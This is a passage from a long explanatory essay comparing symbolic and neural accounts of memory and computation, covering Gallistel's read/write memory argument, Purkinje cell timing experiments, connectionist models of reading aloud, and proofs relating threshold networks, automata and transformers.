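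Gallistel answers that animals use the same fact for purposes nobody could foresee when they learned it. He gives the example of someone whose spouse asks whether they can stop at the cleaners before picking up the children. The answer depends on remembered driving times, the usual wait at the cleaners and the penalty for arriving late. The person learned these facts on different occasions, and no training linked them to this question. The basic case for read/write memory is that any computation can fetch a value from it, whereas a set of weights tuned to produce one response wouldn't help much with a new question like this.

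Some evidence suggests that animals do this too. *The molecular memory code and synaptic plasticity* (Gershman, 2022) describes a 1995 experiment in which an outcome followed five seconds after the end of a first cue. The experimenters then presented the first cue followed by a second cue, without the outcome. The animals responded more strongly to the second cue, although only the first had been directly paired with the outcome. This is hard to explain if they had learned only the strength of an association, but makes sense if they had stored the five-second interval and worked out that the outcome was due sooner after the second cue.

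So at least some learned intervals are available for new inferences, but they could still be stored in the weights. *Key-value memory in the brain* (Gershman, Fiete and Irie, 2025) reviews a kind of network memory close to what Gallistel asks for. It stores each item as a key, which works as an address, and a value, which is the content. To write an item, the network multiplies each number in the key by each number in the value and adds the products to a table of weights. To read it, the network multiplies the weights by a query that resembles the key and adds up the results.

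Suppose a puff of air comes 200 milliseconds after a tone and 300 milliseconds after a light. If the tone has the key (1, 0) and the light has the key (0, 1), storing both intervals sets the two weights to 200 and 300. Querying with the tone's key then returns 1 × 200 + 0 × 300 = 200. As Gallistel says, the receiving unit gets only the products of inputs and weights, but here they are enough to recover the interval.

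The method works less well when keys overlap. If the light had the key (0.8, 0.6), the weights would be 440 and 180, and a query for the tone would return 440. Designers therefore keep the keys well apart or add a step that favours the best match. Transformers, the networks behind today's large language models, add such a step.

This reply to Gallistel has two limits. The memory doesn't measure the interval, so some other part of the brain would have to do that and supply the number. Also, nobody knows whether brains work this way. Gershman and colleagues suggest that the hippocampus holds the keys and the neocortex holds the values, but they call their links between the theory and the brain speculative.

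They also claim, more boldly, that simple trained networks already are key-value memories and never forget. Irie and others had proved that a linear layer trained by the usual small corrections gives the same outputs as a memory that stores every training input as a key and the resulting error signal as its value. To illustrate this, Gershman and colleagues trained a small network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, which it did with about 99 percent accuracy. They then trained it on pictures of clothing, and its accuracy on digits fell to about 9 percent. When they amplified the first task's contribution to the weights, the network could recognise digits again without retraining.

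This shows that a network can lose access to something it still stores. But it doesn't answer the many-to-one objection, because the final weights are a sum that many different training histories could produce. The researchers could amplify the first task's share only because they knew what that share was.

Food-caching birds are a harder test for associative models. In experiments that Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson published in 1998, scrub jays hid worms and peanuts. They looked for the worms after four hours, but went for the peanuts after 124 hours if they had learned that worms go bad. They seemed to remember what they had hidden, where, and how long ago, which is the sort of record Gallistel has in mind. In 2023, Johanni Brea, Clayton and Wulfram Gerstner published an associative network model that accounts for 28 experiments on food-caching birds. Its connections store the caching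 events, and a consolidation process alters these memories over time in a way that indicates their age. The model makes it harder to argue that associative networks can't store such records, though a jay's brain may do it differently.

### The missing code book

A network may retrieve intervals correctly from weights that a scientist cannot interpret. In the example of the tone and the light, if the tone's key is changed to (0.6, 0.8) and the light's to (−0.8, 0.6), the weights become −120 and 340. A query for the tone still returns 0.6 × (−120) + 0.8 × 340 = 200, and a query for the light still returns 300. But a scientist who measured the weights would not recognize either interval in them, and would need to know the keys to decode them.

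Gallistel's complaint that neuroscience has no code book, which the 2021 paper repeats, seems fair. But it is about what scientists know, and a brain could contain a perfectly good code that nobody has worked out yet. (For artificial networks, the feature dictionaries that sparse autoencoders learn are one candidate for a code book.)

Researchers could make progress by storing a known fact in a single cell and looking for what changes. They have come closest to this in the cerebellum.

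### A cell that learns when to pause

If a tone regularly comes a fixed time before a puff of air to the eye, an animal learns to blink just before the puff. The blink depends on Purkinje cells, large neurons in the cerebellum that fire steadily and hold back the signal to blink. After training, the tone makes them pause, and the pause allows the blink. Each Purkinje cell has two kinds of excitatory input. About 200,000 parallel fibres carry signals about the tone and much else, and a single climbing fibre signals the puff.

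In the standard explanation, the timing comes from outside the Purkinje cell. The tone activates different granule cells at different times, and these cells excite the Purkinje cell through the parallel fibres. When the puff comes, the climbing fibre fires, and the parallel-fibre synapses active at that moment become weaker. The next time the tone sounds, the Purkinje cell loses some of its excitation when the puff is due. The pattern of weakened synapses therefore stores the interval between the tone and the puff.

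Johansson, Jirenhed and colleagues (2014), in *Memory trace and timing mechanism localized to cerebellar Purkinje cells*, tested this by bypassing the supposed clock. They used ferrets whose forebrains they had removed under anaesthesia, and replaced the tone with direct electrical stimulation of the parallel fibres and the puff with stimulation of the climbing fibre. The parallel fibres usually received 100 identical pulses a second, so the same fibres were active throughout and the input contained no signal of how much time had passed.

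In the doctoral thesis *A Purkinje cell Timing Mechanism*, Johansson (2015) reports results from 23 cells that learned intervals of 150, 200 or 300 milliseconds. Before training, stimulating the parallel fibres either left a cell's firing unchanged or increased it. After training, the cells paused instead, and the pause was deepest in the last 75 milliseconds before the climbing-fibre signal was due.

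The pause in firing matched the trained interval whether the stimulation was a 17.5-millisecond burst or an 800-millisecond train. Weaker synapses alone are a difficult way to explain this, because if training had weakened the stimulated synapses, firing should have stayed low for as long as the stimulation lasted.

The group also used drugs to find out which parts of the system the pause depends on. Parallel fibres release glutamate, and Purkinje cells have several kinds of receptor for it.

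| What the drug blocked | What it normally does | Effect on the learned pause |
|---|---|---|
| GABA receptors | Let neighbouring neurons inhibit the cell | Little change |
| AMPA-kainate receptors | Let glutamate excite the cell quickly | Little change |
| mGluR1 receptors | Help to weaken synapses during learning, on the standard theory | Little change |
| Three calcium-activated potassium channels | Help to regulate firing | Pause remained, slightly weaker with one drug |
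| mGluR7 receptors | Respond to glutamate by starting a chemical process inside the cell | Pause much weaker or absent |
| Kir3 potassium channels | Quieten the cell | Pause much weaker |

Johansson concludes that the Purkinje cell itself stores the interval. Glutamate acts on mGluR7, which starts a chain of reactions that opens Kir3 channels, and these stop the firing. Something in the chain sets the delay. Johansson suggests that learning selects among regulatory proteins that speed up or slow down the chain, but the experiments didn't test this.

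In *Quantitative properties of the creation and activation of a cell-intrinsic duration-encoding engram* (2022), Gallistel, Johansson and colleagues looked at single trials instead of averages. Their largest data set came from 106 cells in 54 ferrets, trained by stimulating a forepaw, with intervals from 150 to 450 milliseconds. Longer intervals led to later and longer pauses, and the spread of the timings grew in proportion to the interval, as it does in animals' timed behaviour. A single volley of input was enough to trigger the pause.

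### Other explanations

The stimulation might have travelled backwards along the parallel fibres and started the clock in the granule cells. Johansson replies convincingly that a burst of 17.5 milliseconds and a train of 800 milliseconds would then have had to set off the same sequence of activity, and that the later pulses in the long train should have disrupted it.

The drug results are less secure. Neither the drug against mGluR7 nor the one against Kir3 always removed the whole pause, and other cells also have Kir3 channels. Johansson argues against a role for those other cells because blocking two receptors that activate their channels made no clear difference, but one receptor was tested in only three cells and the other in only two.

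It's also unclear where in the cell the memory is. *A biochemical mechanism for time-encoding memory formation within individual synapses of Purkinje cells* (2021), by Mandwal, Orlandi and colleagues, presents a model in which the memory is stored in the chemistry of individual synapses. If the model is right, the memory is both molecular and synaptic, and the experiments count against storage in synaptic strength but not against storage in synapses.

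In the most recent test, *Classical conditioning of Purkinje cell responses in vitro*, Gornov, Moulin and Johansson (2026) tried to train Purkinje cells in slices of mouse cerebellum, where researchers can control drug doses much better. Pairing the two inputs reduced the cells' firing during the stimulation, and a drug that blocks Kir3 prevented this. But the reduction was not timed to the 200-millisecond interval, so the experiment has not yet reproduced the memory of an interval. Gornov and colleagues think the recordings may have been too short for timing to develop, and they leave open whether the learning depended on weaker synapses or on something inside the cell.

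Timing in intact animals may also involve more than one mechanism. *Cerebellar Time and Relative Time* lists timing by networks of granule cells alongside learned pauses in Purkinje cells. In awake mice, *Representations of Subsecond Duration-Based Timing by Complex Spike Synchrony in Cerebellar Purkinje Neurons* found that the time between puffs of air to the whiskers was reflected in how many Purkinje cells responded together, and that a single cell was unlikely to signal it on any given trial. These were responses to the puffs and not learned pauses, so the finding is compatible with Johansson's. One brain region can therefore represent some intervals across a population of cells even if it stores others in single cells.

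### A timer or a symbol

If Johansson is right, the Purkinje cell has a memory that training can set and a signal can trigger, which is more than Gallistel's critics expected to find in one cell. But it may be more like a kitchen timer than the memory cell called LIMIT. A timer set to 200 milliseconds goes off at the right moment, but nothing else can read the number 200 from it. Read/write memory seemed necessary because it would let the brain use a stored interval in different computations, and nobody has shown that another part of the brain can do this with a Purkinje cell's interval.

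The cell also keeps its old contents when it learns a new interval, whereas LIMIT overwrites them. When the Lund group trained one cell with an interval of 200 milliseconds and then with one of 350, the cell ended up with two pauses, one for each interval.

The finding is a problem mainly for the view that all learning consists of changes in connection strength. It does not count against networks in general, because a modeller could give each unit an adjustable delay as well as adjustable weights, and most people would still call the model a network.

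### Looking for the molecule

Gallistel thinks that brains store facts in molecules inside neurons, and that RNA or something like it is a good candidate. His argument is mostly about efficiency. RNA has four letters, so a string of eleven can take about four million forms, enough to count the million one-millimetre paces in a kilometre. Adding a letter uses one molecule of ATP, which supplies the cell with energy, whereas a single nerve impulse uses about 100 million.

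The energy figures are impressive, but the speed is a problem. An ant that takes a million paces in an hour takes about 280 a second. By Gallistel's figures, cells add at most about 100 letters a second to such a string, so the string couldn't change at every pace. Something else would have to record the most recent paces.

The molecular theory also has an awkward history. In the 1960s, researchers reported transferring memories between animals by injecting RNA or brain extracts. By one count, about half of the rodent studies found an effect, and most neuroscientists lost interest. The 2010 blog review of Gallistel and King's book criticized it for reviving the theory without discussing this kind of evidence. Gallistel and King also draw a comparison with genes, which biologists accepted before anyone knew the structure of DNA. The review rejected this comparison because biologists had no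 way to examine that structure at the time, whereas neuroscientists have been examining neurons for a century.

Gershman is more sympathetic and thinks neuroscientists dismissed the early work on flatworms too quickly. In 2018, researchers injected RNA from trained sea slugs into untrained ones, which then showed a similar heightened reflex. In 2021, another team found that roundworms can acquire an aversion to a harmful bacterium by eating the remains of worms that had learned it, and traced the effect to a small RNA. These results are good evidence that molecules can carry a learned change in behaviour. But a heightened reflex or an aversion is much simpler than a number, and neither study found a code in which a molecule could represent any interval or distance.

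Gershman also argues that synapses are too unstable to be the only place where memories are stored. In the auditory cortex of mice, most dendritic spines, the small protrusions that carry synapses, are replaced within about three weeks. Fruit flies can remember an odour they learned to avoid as larvae, even though metamorphosis takes apart many of the relevant connections. Gershman grants that models can explain how memories survive ordinary turnover, for example by spreading a memory over many synapses or rehearsing it, but thinks that their survival through metamorphosis is harder to explain.

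Gershman still gives synapses a role in storage. Changing them may use about a tenth of the cortex's energy, which would be odd if it achieved nothing. On Gershman's proposal, molecules inside neurons store a model of how the world produces what the animal senses, such as the fact that a puff follows a tone after 200 milliseconds. Synapses store a quick way to get from what the animal senses to its likely causes. This division is attractive because the stored facts could stay fixed while changes in the synapses improve how the brain uses them. But it is a theory about what molecules might store, and Gershman calls the precise nature of the molecular store speculative.

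### How clear the two accounts are

If the standard theory of the blink were true, the memory would be fairly easy to decode. In versions where each granule cell fires at its own fixed delay, each synapse would stand for a particular delay, so a scientist who knew the delays could find the weakened synapses and read off the interval. A person could follow this explanation, but it isn't faithful, because the ferrets' Purkinje cells learned the interval without input from granule cells firing at different delays.

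On the symbolic account, which is even simpler, the cell stores 200 milliseconds and pauses at the right time. This seems roughly true of the ferret cells, and researchers can estimate the trained interval from the pause. But the pause is the cell's output, and Gallistel insists that firing expresses a memory and is not the memory itself. Nobody can yet take a trained cell at rest and work out its interval from the molecules inside it. The parts are also only partly separable. Drugs can block the trigger or the channels that stop the firing, but the only known way to change the stored interval is to train the cell again.

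Gallistel's side can therefore say clearly what the cell stores but not what the physical symbol is. Some of the obscurity that Gallistel found in synapses is now in the chemistry of the cell. Gallistel and colleagues hope that the statistics of the pauses will help researchers find the structure that encodes the interval, but finding it may not be enough to make it readable. If the structure is a mixture of regulatory proteins that also varies with the number of pairings or the strength of the stimulus, a scientist would have to separate those influences before reading an interval from it, which is the same difficulty that Gallistel raised about synapses.

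## Reading words aloud

Researchers who study ants and Purkinje cells have to work out mechanisms they did not design. Since the 1980s, psychologists who study reading have also built their own mechanisms, in the form of programs that turn printed words into pronunciations. Some of these programs use explicit rules and others use trained networks, and psychologists have tested both kinds against human readers.

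English is a good test case because its spelling is only partly regular. "Mint" follows the usual links between letters and sounds, as do "lint", "tint" and "print", but "pint" doesn't. Skilled readers pronounce all of these without effort, and they can also read an invented word such as "rint". A model of reading has to handle regular, irregular and invented words.

### Rules and a word list

Before anyone trained a network to read, many psychologists accepted the dual-route model. Coltheart gives the reasoning behind it in *Connectionist Modelling and Cognitive Psychology*. Readers must have stored the pronunciation of "yacht", because no general rule produces it, but they must use rules to pronounce an invented word such as "slint", which they can't have stored. The model therefore has a mental list of known words with their pronunciations, and a set of rules that turn each grapheme (a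 letter or group of letters that stands for one sound, such as "sh") into a sound.

| Word | Word list | Rules | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| mint | Short *i*, as in "hit" | Short *i* | Short *i* |
| pint | Long *i*, as in "bike" | Short *i* | Long *i*, if the list wins |
| rint | No entry | Short *i* | Short *i* |

Only "pint" causes a conflict. Some versions of the model use whichever output is ready first, which is usually the list's. Others combine the two outputs until one pronunciation is strong enough.

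Coltheart had argued since 1978 that no single procedure could read both "pint" and an invented word like "zint" correctly. Because he claimed this was impossible, one working counterexample would refute the claim.

### A network with neither

*A Distributed, Developmental Model of Word Recognition and Naming* (Seidenberg and McClelland, 1989) describes a network with 400 units for spelling, 460 units for sound and 200 hidden units between them. The network contains no list of words and no pronunciation rules.

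The network receives a word as overlapping groups of three letters. "Mint" becomes *_mi*, *min*, *int* and *nt_*, where "_" marks the edge of the word. "Pint" and "rint" share the last two groups with it. Each group switches on about 20 spelling units, and activity passes through weighted connections to the sound units. During training, back-propagation compares the output with the correct pronunciation and changes each weight slightly to reduce the error. Training on "lint", "tint" and "print" pushes the weights for *int* towards a short *i*, while training on "pint" pushes them towards a long one. A new word such as "rint" should get a short *i* because most of the words that resemble it have one.

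Seidenberg and McClelland trained the network on 2,897 one-syllable words, in about 150,000 presentations. It then got 97.3 percent of the words right, all but 77. In 14 of the 77 cases it gave an irregular word a regular pronunciation, as when it rhymed "spook" with "book". In another 14, the experimenters had entered the wrong pronunciation in the training list. For a few of these, including "jays", the network's output was closer to the correct pronunciation than to the wrong one it had been trained on, presumably because of words like "days".

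The network also reproduced differences in how long people take to start saying a word. The network takes the same number of steps for every word, so Seidenberg and McClelland used the size of its error in place of time. In most of their comparisons, people's response time in milliseconds was roughly ten times the error plus a constant of 500 to 600. Both the network and people had the most trouble with rare words whose spelling is misleading.

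### The problem with invented words

In 1990, Derek Besner and colleagues tested the network on two sets of invented words. It got 59 percent of one set and 51 percent of the other right, whereas skilled readers got 94 and 89 percent. The network was scored more strictly, but Plaut, McClelland and colleagues (1996) accept in *Understanding Normal and Impaired Word Reading* that it performed inadequately even allowing for that. Dual-route theorists would expect this result because, on their view, the network had learned something like the word list but not the rules.

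Seidenberg and McClelland blamed the small vocabulary and the way they had coded the words. Plaut and colleagues developed the explanation based on coding. "Log", "glad" and "split" all contain an *l* with the same sound but share no three-letter group, so the network had to learn about *l* separately in each group, and what it learned in one didn't help much in another.

Their new network has separate units for the graphemes before, in and after the vowel, and similar units for sounds. An *l* before the vowel now activates the same unit in "glad" and "split". The network has 105 grapheme units, 100 hidden units and 61 sound units. After training on 2,998 words, it pronounced every word correctly, although it could give only one pronunciation for words that have two, such as "lead".

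On invented words, Plaut and colleagues counted how often people and the network gave the regular pronunciation:

| Invented words | Skilled readers | New network |
|---|---|---|
| Built on consistent endings, such as "hean" (from "dean") | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| Built on inconsistent endings, such as "heaf" (from "deaf") | 78.3% | 72.1% |
| A harder set, with items such as "jinje" | 88.6% | 85.0% |

The lower scores in the second row are not really failures. The network rhymed "grook" with "took", which breaks the usual rule for *oo* but fits 11 of the 12 training words that end in *ook*. People also gave irregular answers in this group, and about 80 percent of those matched the pronunciation of a real word with the same ending.

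A much simplified example shows how one set of weights can handle both "pint" and "rint". Suppose that a single output unit stands for the long *i*, and ignore the hidden units. For any word with the letter *i*, the unit's sum starts at −8. A *p* before the vowel adds 3, an *r* before the vowel subtracts 3, and an *n* or a *t* after the vowel adds 3 each. The unit's activity is 1/(1 + *e*^(−sum)), and the word gets a long *i* if the activity is above 0.5. With these invented weights, the results are:

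| Word | Sum | Activity | Vowel |
|---|---|---|---|
| mint | −8 + 3 + 3 = −2 | 0.12 | Short |
| pint | −8 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 1 | 0.73 | Long |
| print | −8 + 3 − 3 + 3 + 3 = −2 | 0.12 | Short |
| pin | −8 + 3 + 3 = −2 | 0.12 | Short |
| rint | −8 − 3 + 3 + 3 = −5 | 0.01 | Short |

"Pint" gets its long vowel because *p*, *n* and *t* together push the sum just above zero. No single weight stores the word's pronunciation, and the weights for those letters also affect every other word with those letters.

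So Coltheart's claim of impossibility was wrong. He accepted that if the network did what its makers said, the question became which procedure people actually use.

### Reading after brain damage

The best evidence for two routes comes from people who lose part of their ability to read after a brain injury. In surface dyslexia, a person can read invented words but pronounces irregular words as if they were regular, for example by reading "sew" as "sue". In phonological dyslexia, a person can read familiar words but not invented ones. The dual-route model explains both simply, with damage to the word list causing surface dyslexia and damage to the rules causing phonological dyslexia.

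A damaged network can also regularise words. If the weight from *n* in the example falls from 3 to 1.5, the sum for "pint" drops to −0.5 and the network pronounces it to rhyme with "mint". The other four words keep their short vowels. The exception fails first because its sum was closest to the threshold.

Removing units or connections from the 1989 network had a similar effect on rare exceptions, but overall the network did not match patients satisfactorily. Plaut and colleagues got better results by adding a contribution from meaning. If meaning helps with a word like "sew" while the network is learning, the connections from spelling to sound never have to learn the word completely. A patient who loses the support from meaning will then regularise it. The same framework suggests that patients with damage to the connections from spelling to sound could still read familiar words through their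 meanings, but not invented words, because these have no meaning.

This is in a sense a second route, but the part that works from spelling to sound can handle exceptions as well as regular words, and how much each part contributes to a word is a matter of degree. Some patients with surface dyslexia have more trouble the more irregular a word is. That pattern fits a network more naturally than a strict division between rules and exceptions, though the dual-route explanation is still much easier to state.

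### Whether the network is a theory

In *Networks and Theories* (1991), the psychologist Michael McCloskey argued that a network is neither a theory nor a simulation of one, though it may help people to develop theories. A network might match human behaviour because of the principles its makers care about, such as distributed representation, or because of the number of hidden units, the training procedure or the way its makers score the output. If they can't tell which of these matters, they have reproduced the behaviour without explaining it. McCloskey held that a network can support a theory only if it is transparent under analysis, meaning that its makers can find out which of its properties produce the match.

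Researchers disputed why the 1989 network failed on invented words. Everyone could inspect the network, but nobody could tell from its weights whether it failed because it lacked rules or because its makers had coded the letters badly. Plaut and colleagues had to build another network to find out.

The repair's success raised the same question. Plaut and McClelland's earlier version, published in 1993, had both the new coding and "attractors", stable patterns into which the network's activity settles, but they emphasised the attractors. Andrews replied in *What connectionist models can (and cannot) tell us* that the coding alone might explain the improvement. The 1996 results support Andrews, because the first network in that paper has no attractors and still reads invented words about as well as people do.

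If the network succeeds because of its coding, it is more like a rule system than it first seemed. Andrews points out that both now divide words into the same reusable graphemes and sounds, which is close to what Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn had said any adequate model of thought must do. But such elaborate coding of the input and output is not necessary, because Bullinaria built networks without it that read all the words in the 1989 training set and over 95 percent of a standard set of invented words. These networks work through a word one letter at a time, so what they learn about a letter carries over to other positions. What matters may therefore be that the same connections handle the same letter in many words. Researchers reached this clear explanation by comparing networks with one another.

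In *Connectionist Models and Cognitive Theory* (1993), Seidenberg replied to McCloskey that connectionism can supply a small set of general principles that apply in many domains. His central distinction, which Goldsmith quotes, is between descriptive theories, which summarise the data on one task, and explanatory theories, which draw on concepts that have support from elsewhere. The 1989 model uses principles about learning and distributed representation that also appear in models of vision and memory. Combined with the facts of English spelling, these principles explain why an irregular spelling causes less difficulty in common words than in rare ones.

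This is a good answer to the charge that networks have no theoretical content, but a less convincing one to the charge that nobody knows which parts produce the results, since stating a principle doesn't show that it is responsible for them. Plaut and colleagues themselves say that the 1989 paper left much of its theory implicit.

Goldsmith answers that theories belong to scientists, not models, and that modellers often treat a network as an experimental subject. In 1993, for example, David Plaut and Tim Shallice studied networks that reproduced deep dyslexia, in which patients make errors of meaning as well as visual errors. They varied the architecture, the training procedure and the scoring. The pattern of errors hardly changed, and the successful networks all had stable attractors for word meanings. This is the kind of analysis McCloskey asked for. In *Exploring the impact of plasticity-related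 recovery after brain damage*, Welbourne and Lambon Ralph damaged and then retrained a copy of the 1996 reading network to see how recovery affects the pattern of symptoms, an experiment nobody could do on a person.

Coltheart remains sceptical for a different reason. The makers of a network choose how many layers and units it has, but training determines how it divides up the task. This functional architecture, as Coltheart calls it, is what psychologists want to know about, and it may be very hard to discover. To find out whether their network had developed two separate routes, Plaut and colleagues removed hidden units one at a time and counted the exceptions and invented words that each unit helped with. Separate routes should have produced a negative correlation between the two counts, but it was positive, at 0.25.

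Coltheart had objected to a similar test of the 1993 network, arguing that its 100 hidden units were too few for each of about 700 exceptions to have its own unit. The same objection applies here. The test shows that a network can read without separate routes, but a larger network or a brain might still develop them.

In *The neuroconnectionist research programme*, Doerig, Sommers and colleagues (2022) argue that scientists should judge networks as a research programme, not one model at a time. On this view, networks are a language for stating theories, and a failed model is a reason to change some of its assumptions. The repair of the reading network fits this description. But modellers can always blame a failure on a detail, so the defence works only if the changes also lead to new predictions that turn out to be right.

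### What the rules cost

The dual-route model looks simple partly because the list covers the words its rules get wrong. By Coltheart's count, about 700 of some 3,000 words in the training set were exceptions. That number depends on the rules. If *oo* always has the sound in "boot", then "took", "book" and similar words need entries in the list. A special rule for *ook* would make those entries unnecessary, but "spook" would then need one. Each such rule shortens the list but makes the rule system harder to learn.

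Someone also has to decide how the two routes combine. If they race, the pronunciation of "pint" depends on how fast each route runs. Plaut and colleagues complain that theorists who pool the outputs instead rarely explain how. Coltheart prefers models that a psychologist wires by hand, so the functional architecture is clear because the psychologist chose it in advance. Hand-wiring isn't a fault in a theory, but it leaves open how a child could acquire such a system. Coltheart and colleagues did publish a program in 1993 that learned its rules from examples, but Plaut and colleagues point out that the learning procedure already contained a good deal of knowledge about how letters can relate to sounds.

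Networks also have settings that researchers choose by hand. In the word count that Seidenberg and McClelland used, "the" is more than 69,000 times as common as "rake". They presented "the" to the network only about ten times as often, partly because training with the true frequencies would have taken months. A further simulation with a wider range of frequencies gave similar results, but this choice still affects how quickly the network learns rare words.

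No later comparison seems to have settled which architecture people use. In 2007, Conrad Perry, Johannes Ziegler and Marco Zorzi published a hybrid model that keeps a word list but replaces the rules with a small trained network. A model can therefore have two routes without explicit rules, so evidence for two routes is not automatically evidence for a classical architecture.

### Applying the tests

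The dual-route model passes the decodability test easily, since anyone who knows the notation can read a rule or an entry in the list. In the 1996 network, the input and output units have plain meanings but the hidden units don't. The 1989 network is harder to decode. Each spelling unit responds to any of 1,000 three-letter groups, most of which its makers chose at random, so only the pattern across many units identifies a word.

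A person can apply the rules to "rint" in a few seconds. In the 1996 network, the connections from the hidden units to the sound units alone require 6,100 multiplications, which would take about 17 hours at ten seconds each. Someone who finished them would know how the network pronounces "rint" but probably not why. A person can make a good rough prediction much faster, without any arithmetic on weights, by comparing a word's "friends", which have a similar spelling and pronunciation, with its "enemies", which have a similar spelling but a different pronunciation.

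The rule model is also easier to divide into independent parts. Deleting "pint" from the list affects only "pint". In the simplified network, raising *p*'s weight from 3 to 6 would strengthen the correct pronunciation of "pint", but it would also make "pin" sound like "pine" and give "print" a long vowel. The full network has many more weights, but each still affects many words.

The rules are exactly faithful to the rule program but less reliable as an account of how people read. "Mint" is regular, so a simple rule system should treat it like any other regular word. Yet several experiments found that people read regular words more slowly when those words have enemies, especially common ones, although some later studies did not find this. The networks predict such an effect, but the 1996 network overstates it, since its errors depend on consistency even for common words, where people show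 little or no effect. Friends and enemies describe the network's overall behaviour well, but nobody has shown how each hidden unit contributes to that behaviour.

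## One program written as rules and as a network

The rule-based and network models of reading differ in behaviour as well as in architecture, so comparing them can't show how much of the difference in clarity comes from architecture alone. A very small machine allows a fairer comparison, because one can write it as rules or as a network and get exactly the same behaviour.

### A machine that tracks odd and even

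The machine reads a string of 0s and 1s, one symbol at a time, and reports whether it has read an odd number of 1s so far. As a set of rules, it has two states and starts in Even:

| Current state | Reads 0 | Reads 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Even | Stay in Even | Go to Odd |
| Odd | Stay in Odd | Go to Even |

Given the string 1101, it goes to Odd, returns to Even, stays there, and ends in Odd.

Three threshold units, like the one that ran the fan, can do the same job. A unit has the value 1 when it fires and 0 when it doesn't. Let *x* be the current symbol and *s* the last value of the output unit, which starts at 0:

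- *h1* fires if *s* + *x* is at least 1.
- *h2* fires if *s* + *x* is at least 2.
- The output unit fires if *h1* − *h2* is at least 1, and its value becomes the new *s*.

| *s* | *x* | *h1* | *h2* | New *s* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If *s* = 1 means Odd, these four rows are the four entries in the table of rules. The hidden units are easy to interpret too. *h1* fires when at least one of *s* and *x* is 1, and *h2* fires when both are.

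Now mix the hidden units, as in the example of the insect's eight columns:

*g1* = 2*h1* + 3*h2*

*g2* = *h1* + 2*h2*

Each mixture can be a single unit with two steps instead of one. For example, *g1* is 0, 2 or 5 when *s* + *x* is 0, 1 or 2. The mixing is invertible, so *h1* and *h2* can always be recovered from *g1* and *g2*. The output unit undoes the mixing by computing 3*g1* − 5*g2*, which equals *h1* − *h2*, and fires if the result is at least 1. When exactly one of *s* and *x* is 1, *g1* = 2 and *g2* = 1, so the result is 6 − 5 = 1. When both are 1, *g1* = 5 and *g2* = 3, so the result is 15 − 15 = 0.

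The mixed network gives the same answer as the plain one for every string, but neither *g1* nor *g2* now stands for the answer to a simple question. A patient person could still work out how the network operates because there are only three possible pairs of values, but this would be much harder in a large network.

A person can easily simulate all three versions by hand, and in each of them one value shows whether the count is odd. They differ more when someone wants to change the machine, for example to make it report whether it has read any 1s. In the table, one entry changes, so that reading a 1 in Odd leaves the machine in Odd. In the plain network, the output unit loses its connection from *h2*. In the mixed network, both output weights have to change, from 3 and −5 to 2 and −3, and nobody would guess those numbers without working out the mixture.

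The versions also differ in which explanations are faithful to them. For example, "One unit fires only when the state and the symbol are both 1" is true of the plain network but false of the mixed one, even though the two networks give the same output for every input.

The plain network is only slightly less clear than the table. Most of the loss of clarity comes from the mixing, which doesn't change the architecture. Rules can be muddled too. A programmer could write a table with four states, A to D, in which each 1 moves the machine to the next state and D leads back to A. The machine reports "odd" in B and D. It counts in fours for no reason, but it always gives the same answers as the original table.

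### What the equivalence proofs assume

In 1943, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts showed that networks of threshold units can compute any expression built from AND, OR and NOT. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states and a table of moves. In the 1950s, Stephen Kleene proved that threshold networks with loops can do exactly what finite automata can.

A table is easy to turn into a network. Each state gets a unit, and so does each combination of state and symbol. A combination unit fires when its state and symbol are both active, and it switches on the unit for the next state. Turning a network into a table is even simpler, because *n* on-off units have at most 2ⁿ patterns of activity, and each pattern can count as a state.

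The same holds for units with graded values, as long as their precision is limited. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) points out that a recurrent network (one with loops) that stores *D* numbers of *k* bits each is a finite automaton with 2ᵏᴰ states. An equivalent table therefore exists, but for 100 numbers of 16 bits it would have to cover 2¹⁶⁰⁰ states, a number with 482 digits, which is too many for anyone to write down.

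Wells explains in *The External Tape Hypothesis* that a Turing machine can do more than a finite automaton because its tape is potentially infinite. Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved in 1995 that a recurrent network can simulate any Turing machine if its units can hold numbers of unlimited precision.

The trick is to keep the tape inside a number. Write the number in base four, with the digit 1 for each 0 on the tape and the digit 3 for each 1. The string 101 becomes 0.313 in base four, or 55/64. To add a symbol at the front, the network divides the number by four and adds 1/4 or 3/4. To remove one, it multiplies by four and subtracts the first digit. Two such numbers can hold the parts of the tape on either side of the machine's reading head. But every symbol takes two bits, so a 16-bit number has room for only eight symbols, and no physical network has unlimited precision. (Real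 computers aren't full Turing machines either, since their memory is finite.)

Jorge Pérez and colleagues proved a similar result for transformers in *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures* (2019). Their proof puts the Turing machine's table directly into a matrix of weights, with one row for each combination of state and symbol. A simplified matrix for the odd-and-even machine looks like this:

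| | Even | Odd |
|---|---|---|
| Even, reads 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Even, reads 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Odd, reads 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Odd, reads 1 | 1 | 0 |

The network represents the current situation as a list of three 0s and a single 1, such as (0, 1, 0, 0) for a machine in Even that reads a 1. Multiplying the list by the matrix selects the row (0, 1), which stands for Odd. Anyone can read the rules off the weights in the matrix.

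The full proof generously assumes that the transformer has unlimited numerical precision and can produce one output for every step the Turing machine takes. It needs the precision because it works out the reading head's position by averaging all the head's past moves, and each move affects the average less as the run gets longer.

Without these assumptions, transformers are surprisingly limited. In a transformer, a mechanism called attention lets each position in the input draw on other positions. Bergsträßer and colleagues study an idealised version in which each act of attention picks out exactly one position, and they cite a proof that its limits also apply to ordinary transformers with fixed precision. Such a transformer can recognise the strings ab, abab, ababab and so on by checking that the string ends in b, that every b immediately follows an a, and that every a except the first immediately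 follows a b. But no such transformer, whatever its size, can tell in one pass whether a string of a's has an even length if the string can be any length. The odd-and-even machine has the same task when it reads only 1s, and three threshold units can do it in a loop.

A transformer can avoid the problem by writing out intermediate results. If it writes "odd" or "even" after each symbol, its next answer depends only on the last word it wrote and the next symbol, so the small matrix above is enough to compute it. The transformer still has to keep track of its position in the input. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, note that the proven limits on transformers may not hold if people change the architecture or the way the model produces its answers.

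These proofs show only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them or that a trained network will be as tidy as the one in the proof.

### Laying out every case in advance

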